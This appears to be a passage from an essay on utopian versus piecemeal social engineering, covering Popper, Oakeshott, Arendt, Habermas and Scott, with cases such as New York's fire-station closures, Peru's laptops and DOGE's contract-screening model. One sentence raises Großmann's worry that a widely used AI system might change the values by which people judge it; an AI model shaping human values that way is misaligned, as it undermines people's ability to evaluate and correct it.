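Popper also believed that the way real engineers work supported his argument. Nobody could have designed a modern aircraft without first building many worse ones and watching them fail. On this view, someone who tries to build a perfect society at the first attempt is not even following good engineering practice.

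Popper also argued that rebuilding a society, which takes many years and upsets nearly everyone at some point, "demands a strong centralized rule of a few". These rulers would never finish if they stopped for every complaint, so they learn to ignore complaints and then to punish people for making them. But some complaints are correct, and the rulers have few other ways to find out that a measure is doing harm. He concluded that planners with enough power to carry out a blueprint tend to lose the knowledge they need to carry it out well. This is an objection to both the knowledge and the prediction assumptions.

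In China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, the government reorganised farming, village life and steelmaking all at once. Local officials reported harvests far above the real ones, and the state took grain based on those reports. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a private letter to Mao Zedong, who dismissed him and purged others who shared his doubts. The famine continued for about two more years, and historians' estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million. This is what one would expect from Popper's argument, though one case does not establish a general rule.

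Planners can also lose evidence against their plan in a less obvious way, by setting out to change people until they suit the new society. They can then dismiss anyone who dislikes the result as not yet ready for it, so no amount of unhappiness counts against the plan. Großmann raises a recent version of this problem, worrying that a widely used AI system might change the values by which people judge it.

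Popper's remaining argument, in *Utopia and Violence*, was that no experiment can settle which ideal society is the right one. An experiment can show that a drug lowers blood pressure, but not that a long life is better than a short and glorious one. Two utopians with different ideals are therefore like members of rival religions, and if argument fails, each has to give up or use force. Building the ideal society would also take generations, and the designers' grandchildren might not want it. Popper preferred to start from evils such as hunger and unemployment because people agree about those much more easily.

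### What piecemeal reform can leave standing

The most serious objection to Popper is that piecemeal reform can preserve an unjust order. Keenan, in *Comment on Revolution by E P Thompson*, credited reformers with a good deal of enlightened work but complained that they left poverty and inequality "practically untouched". Powerful people can often tolerate any single reform and wait for the next government to weaken it. The people who decide which evils are urgent are also seldom the ones who suffer most from them.

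Britain's abolition of slavery shows how far Popper can answer this. The act of 1833 aimed to end one definite evil and contained no plan for an ideal Jamaica, so it was piecemeal in his sense, even though it upset the whole economy of the islands. It first made most of the freed people work for their old masters as "apprentices" for up to six years. Campaigners published evidence of floggings and other abuse, and the reformers corrected their mistake by ending the apprenticeships early, in 1838. But Parliament also voted £20 million for the owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved, who had no votes and few allies in London. Reformers who rely on complaints to find their mistakes help only people whose complaints reach somebody in power. Popper thought that only democracy allows reform without violence, and he seems to need it here too, so that complaints are heard.

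Some changes also work only if everyone makes them together. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on one morning in September 1967, and it could hardly have switched one type of vehicle at a time. But it changed only that rule, so if accidents had gone up, Swedes would have known the likely cause. The speed and size of a change are therefore weaker signs of utopian engineering than they seem, and it is more useful to ask whether anyone could trace a failure and reverse it.

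### Oakeshott: a blueprint leaves out what nobody can write down

Popper wanted politicians to become better engineers. In *Rationalism in Politics*, Oakeshott (1947) rejected the comparison between politics and engineering, calling it "the myth of rationalist politics". Oakeshott's Rationalist sees politics as a series of problems, each with one best solution that holds everywhere, and would rather invent a new device than repair an old one. Oakeshott mentioned Voltaire's remark that the only way to have good laws is to burn all the existing ones and start again. He traced the attitude partly to Francis Bacon, who in the early seventeenth century hoped for a method of discovery that people could apply "as if by machinery".

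Oakeshott distinguished two kinds of knowledge that always occur together, technical and practical. People can state technical knowledge as rules and learn it from a book. Practical knowledge exists only in use, and people acquire it by working beside someone who already has it. A cookery book may tell a beginner to fry the onions gently for ten minutes. An experienced cook can hear that the heat is too high, but could not say exactly what she is listening for. Falck, in *Romanticism in Politics*, describes practical knowledge as the ability to interpret the rules in use, and says that without it the rules remain "dead and meaningless".

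Oakeshott's essay contains an argument against Rationalism, although he said he was describing it and not trying to refute it. He argued that every activity needs both technical and practical knowledge, and that politics especially needs the practical sort because it deals with people. A blueprint can contain only what can be written down, so a reformer who replaces old institutions with ones built from a blueprint throws away knowledge he needs to make the new ones work.

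This is an attack on the knowledge assumption, but it differs from Hayek's. Hayek's shipper could tell the planning office which steamer is half empty if he had a reason to, whereas Oakeshott's cook can't send her skill to anyone, however willing she is. Oakeshott did not see Hayek as much of an ally. In a verdict on *The Road to Serfdom* quoted in an article from the free-market foundation FEE, he called Hayek's doctrine a "plan to resist all planning", which he thought might be preferable to central planning but came from the same rationalist outlook.

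The obvious reply is that some large designs worked. Oakeshott's own list of rationalist projects includes votes for women and the Beveridge Report of 1942, which became the basis of Britain's post-war welfare state. Few people in Britain would now want to give up either. The Forward's *Between an Ax and a Scalpel* makes the same point about the United States with Social Security (the public pension) and Medicare (health insurance for older people). Japan's post-war constitution may be the hardest case for Oakeshott, because a small group of American officials drafted it in about a week in February 1946 and it lasted for decades without an amendment.

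Oakeshott had a partial answer. In his 1951 lecture *Political Education*, he argued that the good reason for giving women the vote was that they already had the standing of full members of society in most other respects, so the reform removed an inconsistency. His other difficult cases could also be seen as building on existing arrangements. Japan had had a parliament since 1890, and its legislators revised the American draft. Britain had run a compulsory sickness insurance scheme for about thirty years before Beveridge reported.

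This is plausible, but it makes his view hard to test, because historians can, after the fact, find a forerunner for almost every successful reform. I would draw a weaker conclusion from it than he wanted.

 A large design can work if its authors leave enough skilled people and familiar habits in place to run it.

Practised judgement does not always beat a written rule. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared forecasts by clinicians and other experts, such as which prisoners would break parole, with those of a simple formula. The formula did about as well or better in all but one. But someone still had to meet the prisoners and decide what was worth recording.

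AI also complicates Oakeshott's distinction. A language model learns mostly from examples and picks up skills that nobody wrote down as rules. Oakeshott could be right that no rulebook contains the cook's skill, and a machine might still acquire some of it, at least where the practice leaves a record, though much of what a good nurse or hostel manager does leaves hardly any record.

### Arendt: politics does not produce a finished object

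Popper told his readers to stop posing as prophets and become "the makers of our fate", a line that Cornelissen (2014) uses as the epigraph to a chapter on piecemeal engineering in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*. Arendt (1958) argues in *The Human Condition* that the problem starts with the idea of making.

Arendt distinguishes making an object from what she calls action. A carpenter starts with a picture of the table he wants, cuts the wood to fit it, knows when he has finished, and can burn the table if he doesn't like it. Action happens among many people, each of whom can respond with something new. Suppose a woman calls a meeting about a dangerous road. Within a month the meeting has become a campaign against the bus company, two neighbours have stopped speaking, and a shy man has decided to stand for the council. She started all this, but she did not design it and can't undo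 it. It will also never be complete, since, as Arendt puts it, "action has no end".

Arendt argues that making something, such as a table, requires one person or a few to stay in control from beginning to end. In politics, nobody has that control because other people keep starting things of their own. A ruler who wants it must stop the others from acting and have them only carry out orders. An attempt to make a society in this way therefore either fails because people don't comply, or succeeds by taking away their political freedom.

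Arendt traced the attempt back to Plato, who separated those who know what to do from those who do it. He took the model from the Greek household, where the master gave orders and the slaves carried them out. In the *Republic*, his philosopher-king makes the city as a sculptor makes a statue. Arendt did not think such rule had to be cruel. She noted that some Greek tyrants were mild and that one, Periandros of Corinth, tried to abolish slavery. She objected that these governments "work too well", since they give people order and prosperity while sending them home to mind their own business.

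She also thought that making something always involves some violence to the material. This harms no one when the material is wood, but in politics the material is people, and people excuse the violence by saying that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. She doubted that adding moral limits would help much, because people who think only in terms of means and ends will find it hard to rule out any means that works.

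Arendt's argument counts against the aims assumption, because there is no final state to specify, and against the authority assumption, because the planner must take decisions away from everyone else. It is also an unusually direct attack on the bottleneck assumption. She criticised Plato for treating the difficulties of action "as though they were solvable problems of cognition". On her account the future is uncertain because other people are free to begin something, so a cleverer planner would still face the uncertainty. A sufficiently clever planner might predict what most people will do, but she would say that this again treats them as material. It helps that people can make promises, which give the future some stability, and can forgive one another for consequences that nobody intended.

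Arendt's distinction leaves little room for ordinary policy. Someone has to plan and build a town's sewers, and if debate delays them indefinitely, the town risks cholera. Margaret Canovan, in her introduction to the later edition of Arendt's book, reports that many readers were offended by its derogatory references to social concerns. At a conference in Toronto in 1972, Arendt's friend Mary McCarthy asked what would be left of politics without such concerns. Arendt answered that these questions have two sides, and gave housing as an example. She said nobody should need to debate whether everyone ought to have a decent home, but whether new housing should be racially integrated is a political question.

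That answer is sensible, but the line is harder to draw than she implied. People argue about whether a decent home needs its own bathroom and who should pay for it. Her distinction works better for separating the parts of a single policy than for sorting whole policies into two groups. A housing programme produces flats, but it also involves tenants and neighbours who will do things the housing office never planned.

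### Habermas: questions about how to live get treated as technical

Habermas made a similar distinction but was more favorable to technique. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse had argued that modern science and technology were themselves a form of domination, and he hoped for a different kind of science and technology. In the essay *Technology and Science as 'Ideology'* (1968), Habermas replied that technology belongs to human work in general and does little harm in its proper place. He objected to using it as a model for everything else.

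*Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies*, a lecture from the same year (published in translation as Habermas, 1983), gives a shorter version. It defines a technical problem as one about choosing means to a given goal, and a practical problem as one about whether to accept the norms that people live by together. ("Practical" here has little to do with Oakeshott's "practical knowledge".) How to take a motorway across a valley at the lowest cost is a technical problem. Whether the people in the valley want to live beside a motorway, and whether the rest of the country may make them, are practical problems.

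Habermas then argued that since the late nineteenth century, Western governments had increasingly stepped in to keep capitalism stable, and had won people's loyalty with secure incomes and more leisure. In his account, politics became a matter of preventing breakdowns, "just to keep the system going". Economic growth meanwhile came to depend on science and technology, which seemed to advance by a logic of their own. Politicians could therefore present their decisions as necessary for progress. Habermas called this an illusion, since social interests still determined which technologies people developed and how fast.

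He argues that experts can solve a technical problem without public discussion, but only the people who must live under a norm can settle, by discussing it, whether to accept it. A government that treats practical problems as technical ones therefore decides how people should live without asking them, and voters can only choose between rival teams of administrators. This counts against the bottleneck assumption, because the missing element is discussion rather than technique. It also counts against the experts' authority, since technical skill gives nobody the right to decide a practical question.

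He thought this outlook was in one way less deceptive than older ideologies, because it did not pretend that anyone was already living the good life. But it was harder to resist. A worker can dispute the claim that his wage is fair, but it is much less clear how he would dispute the claim that fairness is not at issue.

Habermas's distinction holds up better than his description of the 1960s, which seems exaggerated. Americans were fighting over civil rights and Vietnam, and students were protesting in the streets of Paris and Berlin. Habermas knew this, and in the essay he looked to the student protesters to bring practical questions back into politics. But people have kept arguing about abortion, religion and immigration since then, which suggests that governments find it harder to keep such questions out of politics than he feared.

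The best reply to the distinction is that some ends are nearly universal. Almost no parent wants a child to die of measles. A health ministry that asks only how to vaccinate the most children is not assuming a contested view of the good life, and children might die during a long public debate about ends. Isaiah Berlin made the general point in a 1958 remark that Cornelissen quotes. He said that where people agree on ends, the only questions left are technical ones about means, which experts or machines could settle.

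Habermas could accept most of this, since he never denied that technical problems exist. The ministry will also soon face practical questions. It may have to decide whether to compel parents who refuse, or whether to spend its last million on reaching a few remote villages or on hip operations for the old. Still, the reply narrows his argument considerably, because a government that concentrates on preventing children's deaths has much less to ask the public about than one that wants to redesign the family. Popper had a similar reason for starting from evils.

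### One plan, four objections

In a hypothetical city, 2,000 people live in hostels, cars and doorways. The mayor sets up an office to end homelessness within three years. The office will build 2,000 small flats, assign them through a central database, close the hostels and fine anyone who sleeps in a park, all starting on the same day.

Popper would first worry about the evidence. A year later the street count might be down by half, but people avoiding a fine may have moved into the woods, where nobody counts them. He would drop the fines and try the flats in one district. Suppose the north and south of the city are much alike, each has 400 homeless people, and only the north gets flats. After a year the north has 250 and the south has 360, because rents fell everywhere. The flats seem to account for about 110 of the north's drop of 150, as long as nobody moved between the districts. If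 the result held up, Popper would not object to building flats across the city.

Oakeshott would want to visit the hostels before they closed, because some of what their staff know cannot be written down. A night manager could record in the database that one man will refuse any flat where he can't keep his dog, though Hayek would ask whether anyone had given her a reason to. No entry could capture how she calms a frightened man at three in the morning, or how she tells which quarrels will blow over. If the office replaces her with new staff and a manual, it loses this knowledge, and a successful trial in the north might not reveal the loss if the trial depended on people like her.

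Arendt would welcome the flats, but she would want the residents, including the new tenants, to argue about where to put them and who should live next to whom. She would be suspicious of the word "end" if the office meant that the city would one day be finished. A family somewhere will fall behind with the rent within a week of the office declaring success. The new tenants might form an association, fight the rule against overnight visitors and put up a candidate against the mayor.

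Habermas would examine the office's assumptions. Its staff are working out how to house 2,000 people at the lowest cost, but they have not asked whether investors should be free to keep flats empty, or whether someone may turn down a flat and go on sleeping in the park. They have also decided who deserves a home first by choosing how the database ranks people, though they may think of this as a software setting.

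A well-run trial in the north would satisfy Popper, but it would not satisfy Habermas if nobody in the district had a say in what counted as success. If instead the whole city, including homeless people, argued about the plan for a year and then voted for the mayor's original version, Habermas would have much less to object to, and Arendt would value at least the year of public debate. The night manager would still lose her job, and Popper would still object that nobody could tell which part of the plan worked.

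## Engineering methods tried on social problems, 1966–2025

In the 1960s the American government had good reason to trust its engineers. The Manhattan Project had built an atomic bomb in about three years, and the Apollo programme was on course for the Moon. In *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, Green and Kolesar (2004) recall people seriously asking why a country that could land a man on the Moon couldn't deal with its social problems the same way.

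### Weinberg's technological fixes

In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, argued that a social problem exists because many people behave in ways that harm society, and that solving it means persuading or forcing each of them to change. He called this "social engineering", meaning laws, schooling and moral appeals. Popper had used the term differently. Because solving a technological problem requires decisions from far fewer people, Weinberg asked how many social problems would yield to a "Quick Technological Fix", a device that removes the problem without changing anyone's attitudes, or at least makes it easier to solve.

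He thought mass production had already done this for poverty by making enough for everyone, even if goods were distributed unfairly. He considered the hydrogen bomb the nearest thing to a fix for war, because it left leaders with no rational alternative to peace. With the intra-uterine device (IUD), a woman had to decide about contraception only once, rather than every day as with the pill. Nuclear reactors would desalinate seawater, so Californians could keep watering their lawns without taking river water from other people. He also borrowed the campaigner Ralph Nader's idea that safer cars would save lives sooner than lessons in careful driving.

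Nader's idea has worked best. American road deaths have fallen from about 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to below 1.5 now. Seat belts and stronger cars account for much of the fall, but better roads and drink-driving laws also helped, and many people wore seat belts only after further laws required it.

The IUD did much worse in India, the country Weinberg used as his example. The government set targets for insertions in the mid-1960s, but many women suffered bleeding, clinics gave them little follow-up care, and news of these problems spread. Insertions peaked at about 900,000 a year, then fell by nearly half over the next two years. Large desalination plants were eventually built, but mostly later than the ten to twenty years he predicted, and mostly without nuclear reactors. He hoped for water at under ten cents per thousand gallons, about a dollar in today's money, but even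 the cheapest large plants now charge somewhat more.

Weinberg acknowledged that technological fixes were "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold only until something disturbs them, as with a peace that depends on bombs. He expected them mainly to buy time. He accepted that technology would never replace social engineering, and gave the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools as an example of something a device could not do. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, reads him as hinting that engineers might eventually supplant social scientists. This reading fits the question in Weinberg's title better than it fits his answer.

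He also admitted that people would probably have worried much less about running out of energy if nuclear power had not offered a neat solution. This was damaging because he ran a nuclear laboratory and was asking the government to use such laboratories on social problems.

One idea he called fanciful was to give every Black family in Watts an air conditioner and free electricity. People had rioted in that Los Angeles district in 1965, and the theory was that riots are more likely in hot weather. Air conditioning might have reduced rioting, but it would not have changed the police or the lack of jobs, which many residents thought were the problem.

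### New York's fire stations

New York City tried engineering methods for much longer. In 1968 Mayor John Lindsay's administration partnered with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that grew out of wartime work for the Air Force. Fire alarms had risen from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the number of firefighters had hardly changed. Some fire companies (crews with an engine or ladder truck) went out more than 8,000 times a year, nearly once an hour.

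By Green and Kolesar's account, RAND's researchers went to fires, slept in firehouses and spent months cleaning up punch cards that nobody had ever analysed. Most people at the fire department expected the answer to be a modern communications system, but the researchers concluded that the number and location of fire companies mattered more. Peter Kolesar was on the team, so the account is informed but not neutral.

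Kolesar wondered one day why there was no simple law that would show how many companies a district needed. Edward Blum, who led the project, replied at once that there was one, because distance is the square root of area. Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, confirmed the rule with theoretical models, simulations and measurements:

average distance = k × √(A / N)

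Here A is the area of the district, N is the number of companies free to respond, and k is a constant that depends on things like the street plan. If 25 companies share 25 square miles, each covers about one square mile. With 100 companies, each covers a quarter of a square mile, a square half as wide, so the average trip is half as long.

If the city removes 20% of the available companies, N falls by 20% and the distance grows by a factor of √(1/0.8), or about 12%. An average trip of half a mile becomes 0.56 miles, which takes 101 seconds instead of 90 at 20 miles an hour. To a city that is running out of money, 11 extra seconds looks small compared with the savings.

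But N counts only the companies that are free. *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* estimates the number of busy companies by multiplying the number of alarms per hour by the total engine time each alarm takes. Suppose a district has 25 companies, each with one engine. On a quiet afternoon 5 are out, so closing 5 companies reduces the number free from 20 to 15 and lengthens the average trip by about 15%. On a bad evening there are ten alarms an hour, each taking 1.5 hours of engine time, so 15 companies are out. The same closures then reduce the number free from 10 to 5 and lengthen the average trip by 41%. The formula is fine, but applying it to an average day underestimates how much closures lengthen trips on the busy nights that matter most.

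The city used the models to decide where to cut. RAND's researchers sorted neighbourhoods into seven classes of fire hazard and compared response times within each class. An area that did better than its class average could lose a company. A second model compared possible closures there and identified the one that would add least to travel times. The fire department closed six companies and moved seven in 1972, and made further cuts as the city's finances got worse. Green and Kolesar put the early savings at $5 million a year, on a budget of $375 million, for research that cost about $500,000 a year. When the firefighters' union and some neighbourhoods sued, the analysis helped the city win.

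The researchers had noticed that alarms peaked every evening while the number of companies on duty stayed the same around the clock. They worked out several ways to match staffing to alarms, but the union defeated all of them. The city thus dropped an idea that would have put more crews on duty when fires were most common, and went ahead with closures in areas where residents had less power to object.

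### What the model left out

The model measured how quickly an engine reached the alarm box, although the city cared about deaths and burnt homes. Thomson (2012) quotes a 1975 article in which the researchers presumed that faster responses would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". One of them, Edward Ignall, had already asked in an internal memo what a minute of response time was worth, and proposed using the department's property damage records to find out.

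RAND later published a partial answer, *Fire Severity and Response Distance*, which found that in wooden and other non-fireproof buildings, the share of fires that were already serious when the engines arrived typically rose by about 5% with each extra mile the engines had to travel. This suggests that a few hundred extra feet matter little on average, but it is little help in judging the effect of a night when the three nearest companies are all out on calls.

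Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, two epidemiologists, have been the model's most persistent critics. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), an excerpt from their 1998 book, they point out that after firefighters reach the alarm box, it can take another two to ten minutes to get the first water on the fire, and longer in a crowded tenement than in a family house. They also object to RAND's data, which covered 2,000 trips but only fifteen vehicles, eleven of them in Lower Manhattan and none of them an engine. *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* concluded from this field experiment that traffic and the hour of day made little difference. The Wallaces reply that the fire department's earlier timings had shown the opposite.

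The most serious flaw was in the comparison of areas. The city had put many companies in the South Bronx because the area had many fires, and response times were short because the companies were close together. A rule that takes companies from areas with short response times will tend to take them from the areas with the most fires. Thomson found the same pattern decades later. Of 26 companies that the city closed in 2003 or planned to close in 2011, 21 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls.

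### Why people still disagree about the cause

The Bronx lost about 100,000 homes, roughly one in five, to arson and abandonment between 1970 and 1981, according to Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx*. According to Penguin Random House's description of *The Fires*, by the journalist Joe Flood, fires displaced more than 600,000 New Yorkers, "all thanks to" the withdrawal of fire protection on the basis of RAND's models. Flood himself seems to have been more careful. In New Politics' summary of the book, the budget crisis, a reforming mayor and an ambitious fire commissioner also played a part.

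The dates don't fit the bold claim. Alarms had nearly doubled before RAND made any recommendations, and the Wallaces themselves date the sudden spread of building fires to 1968, four years before the first closures.

The historian Bench Ansfield offers a rival explanation in *Born in Flames*, reviewed in Metropolitics, arguing that landlords burned their buildings for the insurance. After the riots of the 1960s, the federal government set up a programme to keep fire insurance available in poor areas, and the programme let owners insure buildings for far more than their market value. One Bronx landlord bought a block for $5,000, insured it for at least fifty times as much, and in 1976 hired a handyman to set fire to it with 17 families inside, but the handyman botched the job. Temple University (2025), where Ansfield teaches, reports the thesis as a claim about only the most destructive fires.

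Ansfield's best evidence is that public housing in the same neighbourhoods hardly burned. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because public housing was mostly built of concrete, through which fire spreads less easily. But Ansfield adds that thousands of ordinary flats also escaped the fires after the city took them over from landlords who owed tax, which is harder to explain by fire cover. The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?* also describes tens of thousands of apartment buildings burning across the country during the decade, which New York's closures can't have caused.

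In *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood*, Wolfe defends the fire chief, John O'Hagan, whom she evidently knew well. She counts 28 companies disbanded and 23 opened between 1965 and 1977, and says the Bronx gained ten and lost five. Green and Kolesar count 24 closed locations by 1978, and the Wallaces count 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975. These totals cover different years, and some count a company that moved a few streets as lost. Wolfe also reports that deaths in fires fell from 310 in 1970 to 245 in 1975, but this doesn't settle much because many of the fires were in vacant buildings.

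Nobody knows how common arson was. Wolfe quotes Flood, who put it below 7%, and a fire chief of the time, who estimated 25 to 40% of fires in buildings. Metropolitics reports 13,752 verified cases for 1976, which would be about a quarter of the 56,810 building fires in Wolfe's table for that year.

The two explanations are compatible. A landlord may start a fire, but the speed and number of the engines help determine whether it destroys one flat or the whole building. During the same years the city also put fewer firefighters on each engine, sent fewer engines to many alarms and cut its fire marshals, who investigate arson, to 35. Popper predicted that changing many things together would cause this kind of confusion. The evidence doesn't support the idea that a formula burned down the Bronx. The closures probably made the losses worse, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

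### What made the fires a wicked problem

Rittel and Webber published their essay on wicked problems in 1973, between the first and second rounds of closures. The essay lists ten properties of such problems, and New York's fires illustrate three of them well.

A wicked problem has no agreed formulation, because each description of it implies a remedy. RAND described a mismatch between fire companies and alarms, so its remedy was to move companies, and a better model would have helped only with that mismatch. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon, used RAND's alarm figures in a 1970 memo to call fires a "leading indicator" of social pathology in poor neighbourhoods, which put the blame on the residents. That year the fire chief for the South Bronx, Charles Kirby, wrote that fire was largely a social problem. He meant bad housing and uncollected rubbish, and he wanted a senior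 fire officer to sit on the city's housing agencies. If Ansfield is right, the remedy was to reform insurance.

A wicked problem also has no stopping rule. Someone solving an equation knows when she has finished, but a planner stops when the money, the time or her patience runs out. Whether New York had finished the job of getting to serious fires quickly depended on which figure it used. Its average response time between 2002 and 2010 was four minutes and one second, one second over the four minutes in the national guideline. But the guideline asks for 90% of responses within four minutes, and Thomson found that 46% took longer.

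Finally, solutions to social problems cannot be tried out without consequences. Rittel and Webber's example was a motorway, which nobody can build just to see how it works and then easily correct. RAND built its simulation partly because testing new arrangements on real fires would have been too dangerous. But the simulation covered the movements of fire engines and left out landlords, who might notice that engines were taking longer to arrive.

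Some decisions are easier to reverse than others. A city can reopen a fire company, but it can't restore a tenement that burned in the meantime. It can move an ambulance back the next day. In the late 1960s another analyst, E. S. Savas, simulated the ambulance service in one Brooklyn hospital district and found that ambulances should wait near the people likely to call them instead of at the hospital. The city tried this in that district, then adopted it generally, and was still parking ambulances at the kerb when Green and Kolesar wrote in 2004. More than 40 American police departments received a related model for allocating police cars. It underestimated delays because many calls need more than one car, so Linda Green built a new version that allowed for this. These were successes for the engineering approach. People agreed that ambulances should arrive sooner, and mistakes were easy to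 correct.

### Scott: simplification and force

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott explained why officials like measures such as average response time. A state can't tax, conscript or help people it can't count and locate. It therefore imposes surnames, property maps and standard weights, which reduce a complicated society to records a clerk can read. Scott called this making society "legible".

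His first example is forestry in Prussia and Saxony, where foresters in the late eighteenth century learned to describe a forest as a quantity of timber. They then planted new forests to match that description, with spruces of the same age in straight rows. The first generation grew very well, partly because the old mixed forest had built up the soil. Yields fell badly in the second generation, a lifetime later, because the foresters' tables had left out the undergrowth, insects and fungi that kept the soil fertile.

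Scott argued that the worst social disasters combine four conditions. Officials simplify nature and society so that they can administer them, which he did not think was enough to cause a disaster by itself. They also hold a "high-modernist" faith, his term for excessive confidence that science can redesign every part of life. The state is willing and able to force the design on people, and civil society is too weak to resist.

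Tanzania in the 1970s met all four. President Julius Nyerere's government moved at least five million people from scattered homesteads into planned villages, many of them along roads, where officials could provide schools and clinics. Nyerere meant well and had at first opposed using force. But soldiers and party officials burned some of the old houses, and many farmers ended up far from fields whose soil they knew. Harvests suffered, and the country had to import large amounts of food.

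New York had the simplification and much of the confidence. It also had elections, courts and strong unions, which may be why it did nothing on the Tanzanian scale. But the protection was uneven. According to the Wallaces, white and integrated middle-class neighbourhoods often got their fire companies back, while poor neighbourhoods did not. Scott's fourth condition can therefore hold in only part of a city.

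A reasonable objection to Scott is that he mainly studied failures. Governments have to count and simplify to run a pension system or trace an epidemic. Scott accepted this, and credited the US Centers for Disease Control's network of reporting hospitals with the early recognition of AIDS. His four conditions are useful because they don't rule out all simplification. They suggest looking at whether the people a scheme affects can refuse it.

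### One laptop per child in Peru

One Laptop per Child was a project to give every child in poor countries a cheap, sturdy computer. Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched it in 2005, believing that children with their own laptops would largely teach themselves. Peru, the biggest customer, bought more than 800,000 machines.

*Technology and Child Development* (2012), by Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, reported a randomized trial of the laptops in 319 rural primary schools in Peru. A lottery decided which schools received laptops first, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike. The programme raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18. After about 15 months, children in the laptop schools were using computers much more at school and at home, but they did no better in mathematics or language. They did not read more, although the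 laptops came loaded with some 200 books. They did make small gains on tests of general reasoning and verbal fluency.

In *Laptops in the Long Run*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues followed 531 rural schools for ten years through official records to test whether 15 months had been too short for benefits to appear. They found no significant effect on academic performance, finishing school or going to university, and some evidence that pupils moved up through the grades more slowly. The children were better at using computers, but the earlier gains in reasoning did not reappear. Teachers had received some training but made little use of the laptops in class.

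The laptop programme's results are unusually strong evidence because the lottery rules out most other explanations, but they apply to that particular programme, in schools that mostly had no internet connection. In Delhi, Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian ran a trial of an after-school programme whose software tested each child and set exercises at that child's level. After four and a half months, the children who had won places were well ahead of the others in mathematics and Hindi. The programme also included small-group teaching by a person, and the trial could not separate the effect of the teaching from that of the software. Still, the programme started from the diagnosis that many pupils were years behind the syllabus and could not follow the lesson, a problem that a plain laptop does not address.

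In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), the writer Evgeny Morozov attacked "solutionism", the habit of recasting social questions as problems that technology can solve, without first asking what the questions are. One of his examples is a dustbin with a camera in its lid. It photographed what a household threw away and posted the pictures on Facebook, so that people would compete to recycle more. Morozov accepted that this might increase recycling, but he worried that people who recycle to win points would stop asking why they should recycle, or why shops sell so much packaging.

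Solutionism can also become a cycle in which each fix causes the next problem. In January 2018, apparently in response to complaints about manipulation, Facebook changed its news feed to show more posts from friends and family that would start conversations. An essay in The New Atlantis argues that this may have made things worse in countries such as Sri Lanka, because a shocking rumour from a friend starts more conversation than almost anything else. Mobs in Sri Lanka attacked mosques and Muslim-owned shops after rumours spread on the site.

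Morozov's term "solutionism" is easy to misuse, because a critic can apply it to any new device, including one that works. Only a trial can show whether a device works. Peru's laptops were a failure because test scores did not improve, and it took careful research by two teams to show this.

### The Department of Government Efficiency

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created by executive order in January 2025, used AI to decide what the federal government should stop doing. Despite its name, it was a team working out of the White House, and Elon Musk led it in practice until the end of May. Musk had earlier suggested that it could cut $2 trillion from a federal budget of nearly $7 trillion.

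ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained code that a DOGE engineer had written to find unnecessary contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals. The code sent roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract to a general-purpose language model, which was instructed to label the contract "munchable" if the department could do without it. Contracts that directly supported patient care were meant to be exempt. The model marked more than 2,000 contracts as munchable, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. It also estimated contract values, putting about 1,100 at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

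The engineer told ProPublica that his code had made mistakes and that nobody should simply do what it recommended. The department said its staff reviewed each decision. ProPublica confirmed that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list, but could not tell how much the AI had influenced any of the cancellations. A stronger model that read whole contracts would make fewer of these errors, but someone would still have to decide whether research that may help patients in ten years counts as patient care.

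The claimed savings were also far too high. By October 2025 DOGE's website claimed $214 billion in total. Much of the contract portion came from counting the most an agency could have spent, rather than what it expected to spend. For example, an agency might be allowed to order up to $100 million of computer support, have spent $8 million, and expect to need another $7 million. Cancelling the contract would save $7 million, but a count based on the ceiling would record $92 million. In August 2025 Politico compared DOGE's claims with federal spending records. It judged about $1.4 billion to be real out of the $32.7 billion in contract savings that it could check, though this was not an official audit. Some errors were obvious, such as an early entry that listed an $8 million contract as $8 billion.

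Total federal spending rose in the 2025 financial year, but DOGE had no control over pensions, health insurance and interest on the debt, which make up most of the budget. The federal workforce shrank by more than 200,000 during the year and should cost less in future. However, the largest group of leavers had accepted an offer of several months' pay to resign, which needed no AI. If the law fixes most of the spending, the obstacle to cutting it was mainly a lack of votes in Congress rather than a lack of information about where the waste was.

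### Fixes that worked

Some technological fixes have worked better than almost any social reform. Too little iodine can cause goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland, and a severe shortage during pregnancy can damage the child's brain. Swiss authorities began adding iodine to table salt in 1922, and American manufacturers followed in 1924. Adding iodine cost very little, and nobody had to change what they ate.

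Feyrer, Politi and Weil used American military records to compare men born before and after the introduction of iodized salt, in places with more and less natural iodine. For the quarter of the population that had been most deficient, they estimated a gain of about 15 IQ points. They also found that iodization increased deaths from thyroid disease before its benefits arrived, mostly among older people in the places that had been most deficient. Smallpox vaccination has an even better record. The disease killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the last person to catch it naturally fell ill in 1977.

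Three rules for technological fixes offer one explanation of why these succeeded where the laptops failed. The science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson proposed the rules in *Nature* in 2008. Pielke's *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* presents them as an answer to Weinberg's question. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* describes the rules and the comparison they are based on, between vaccinating children and teaching them to read.

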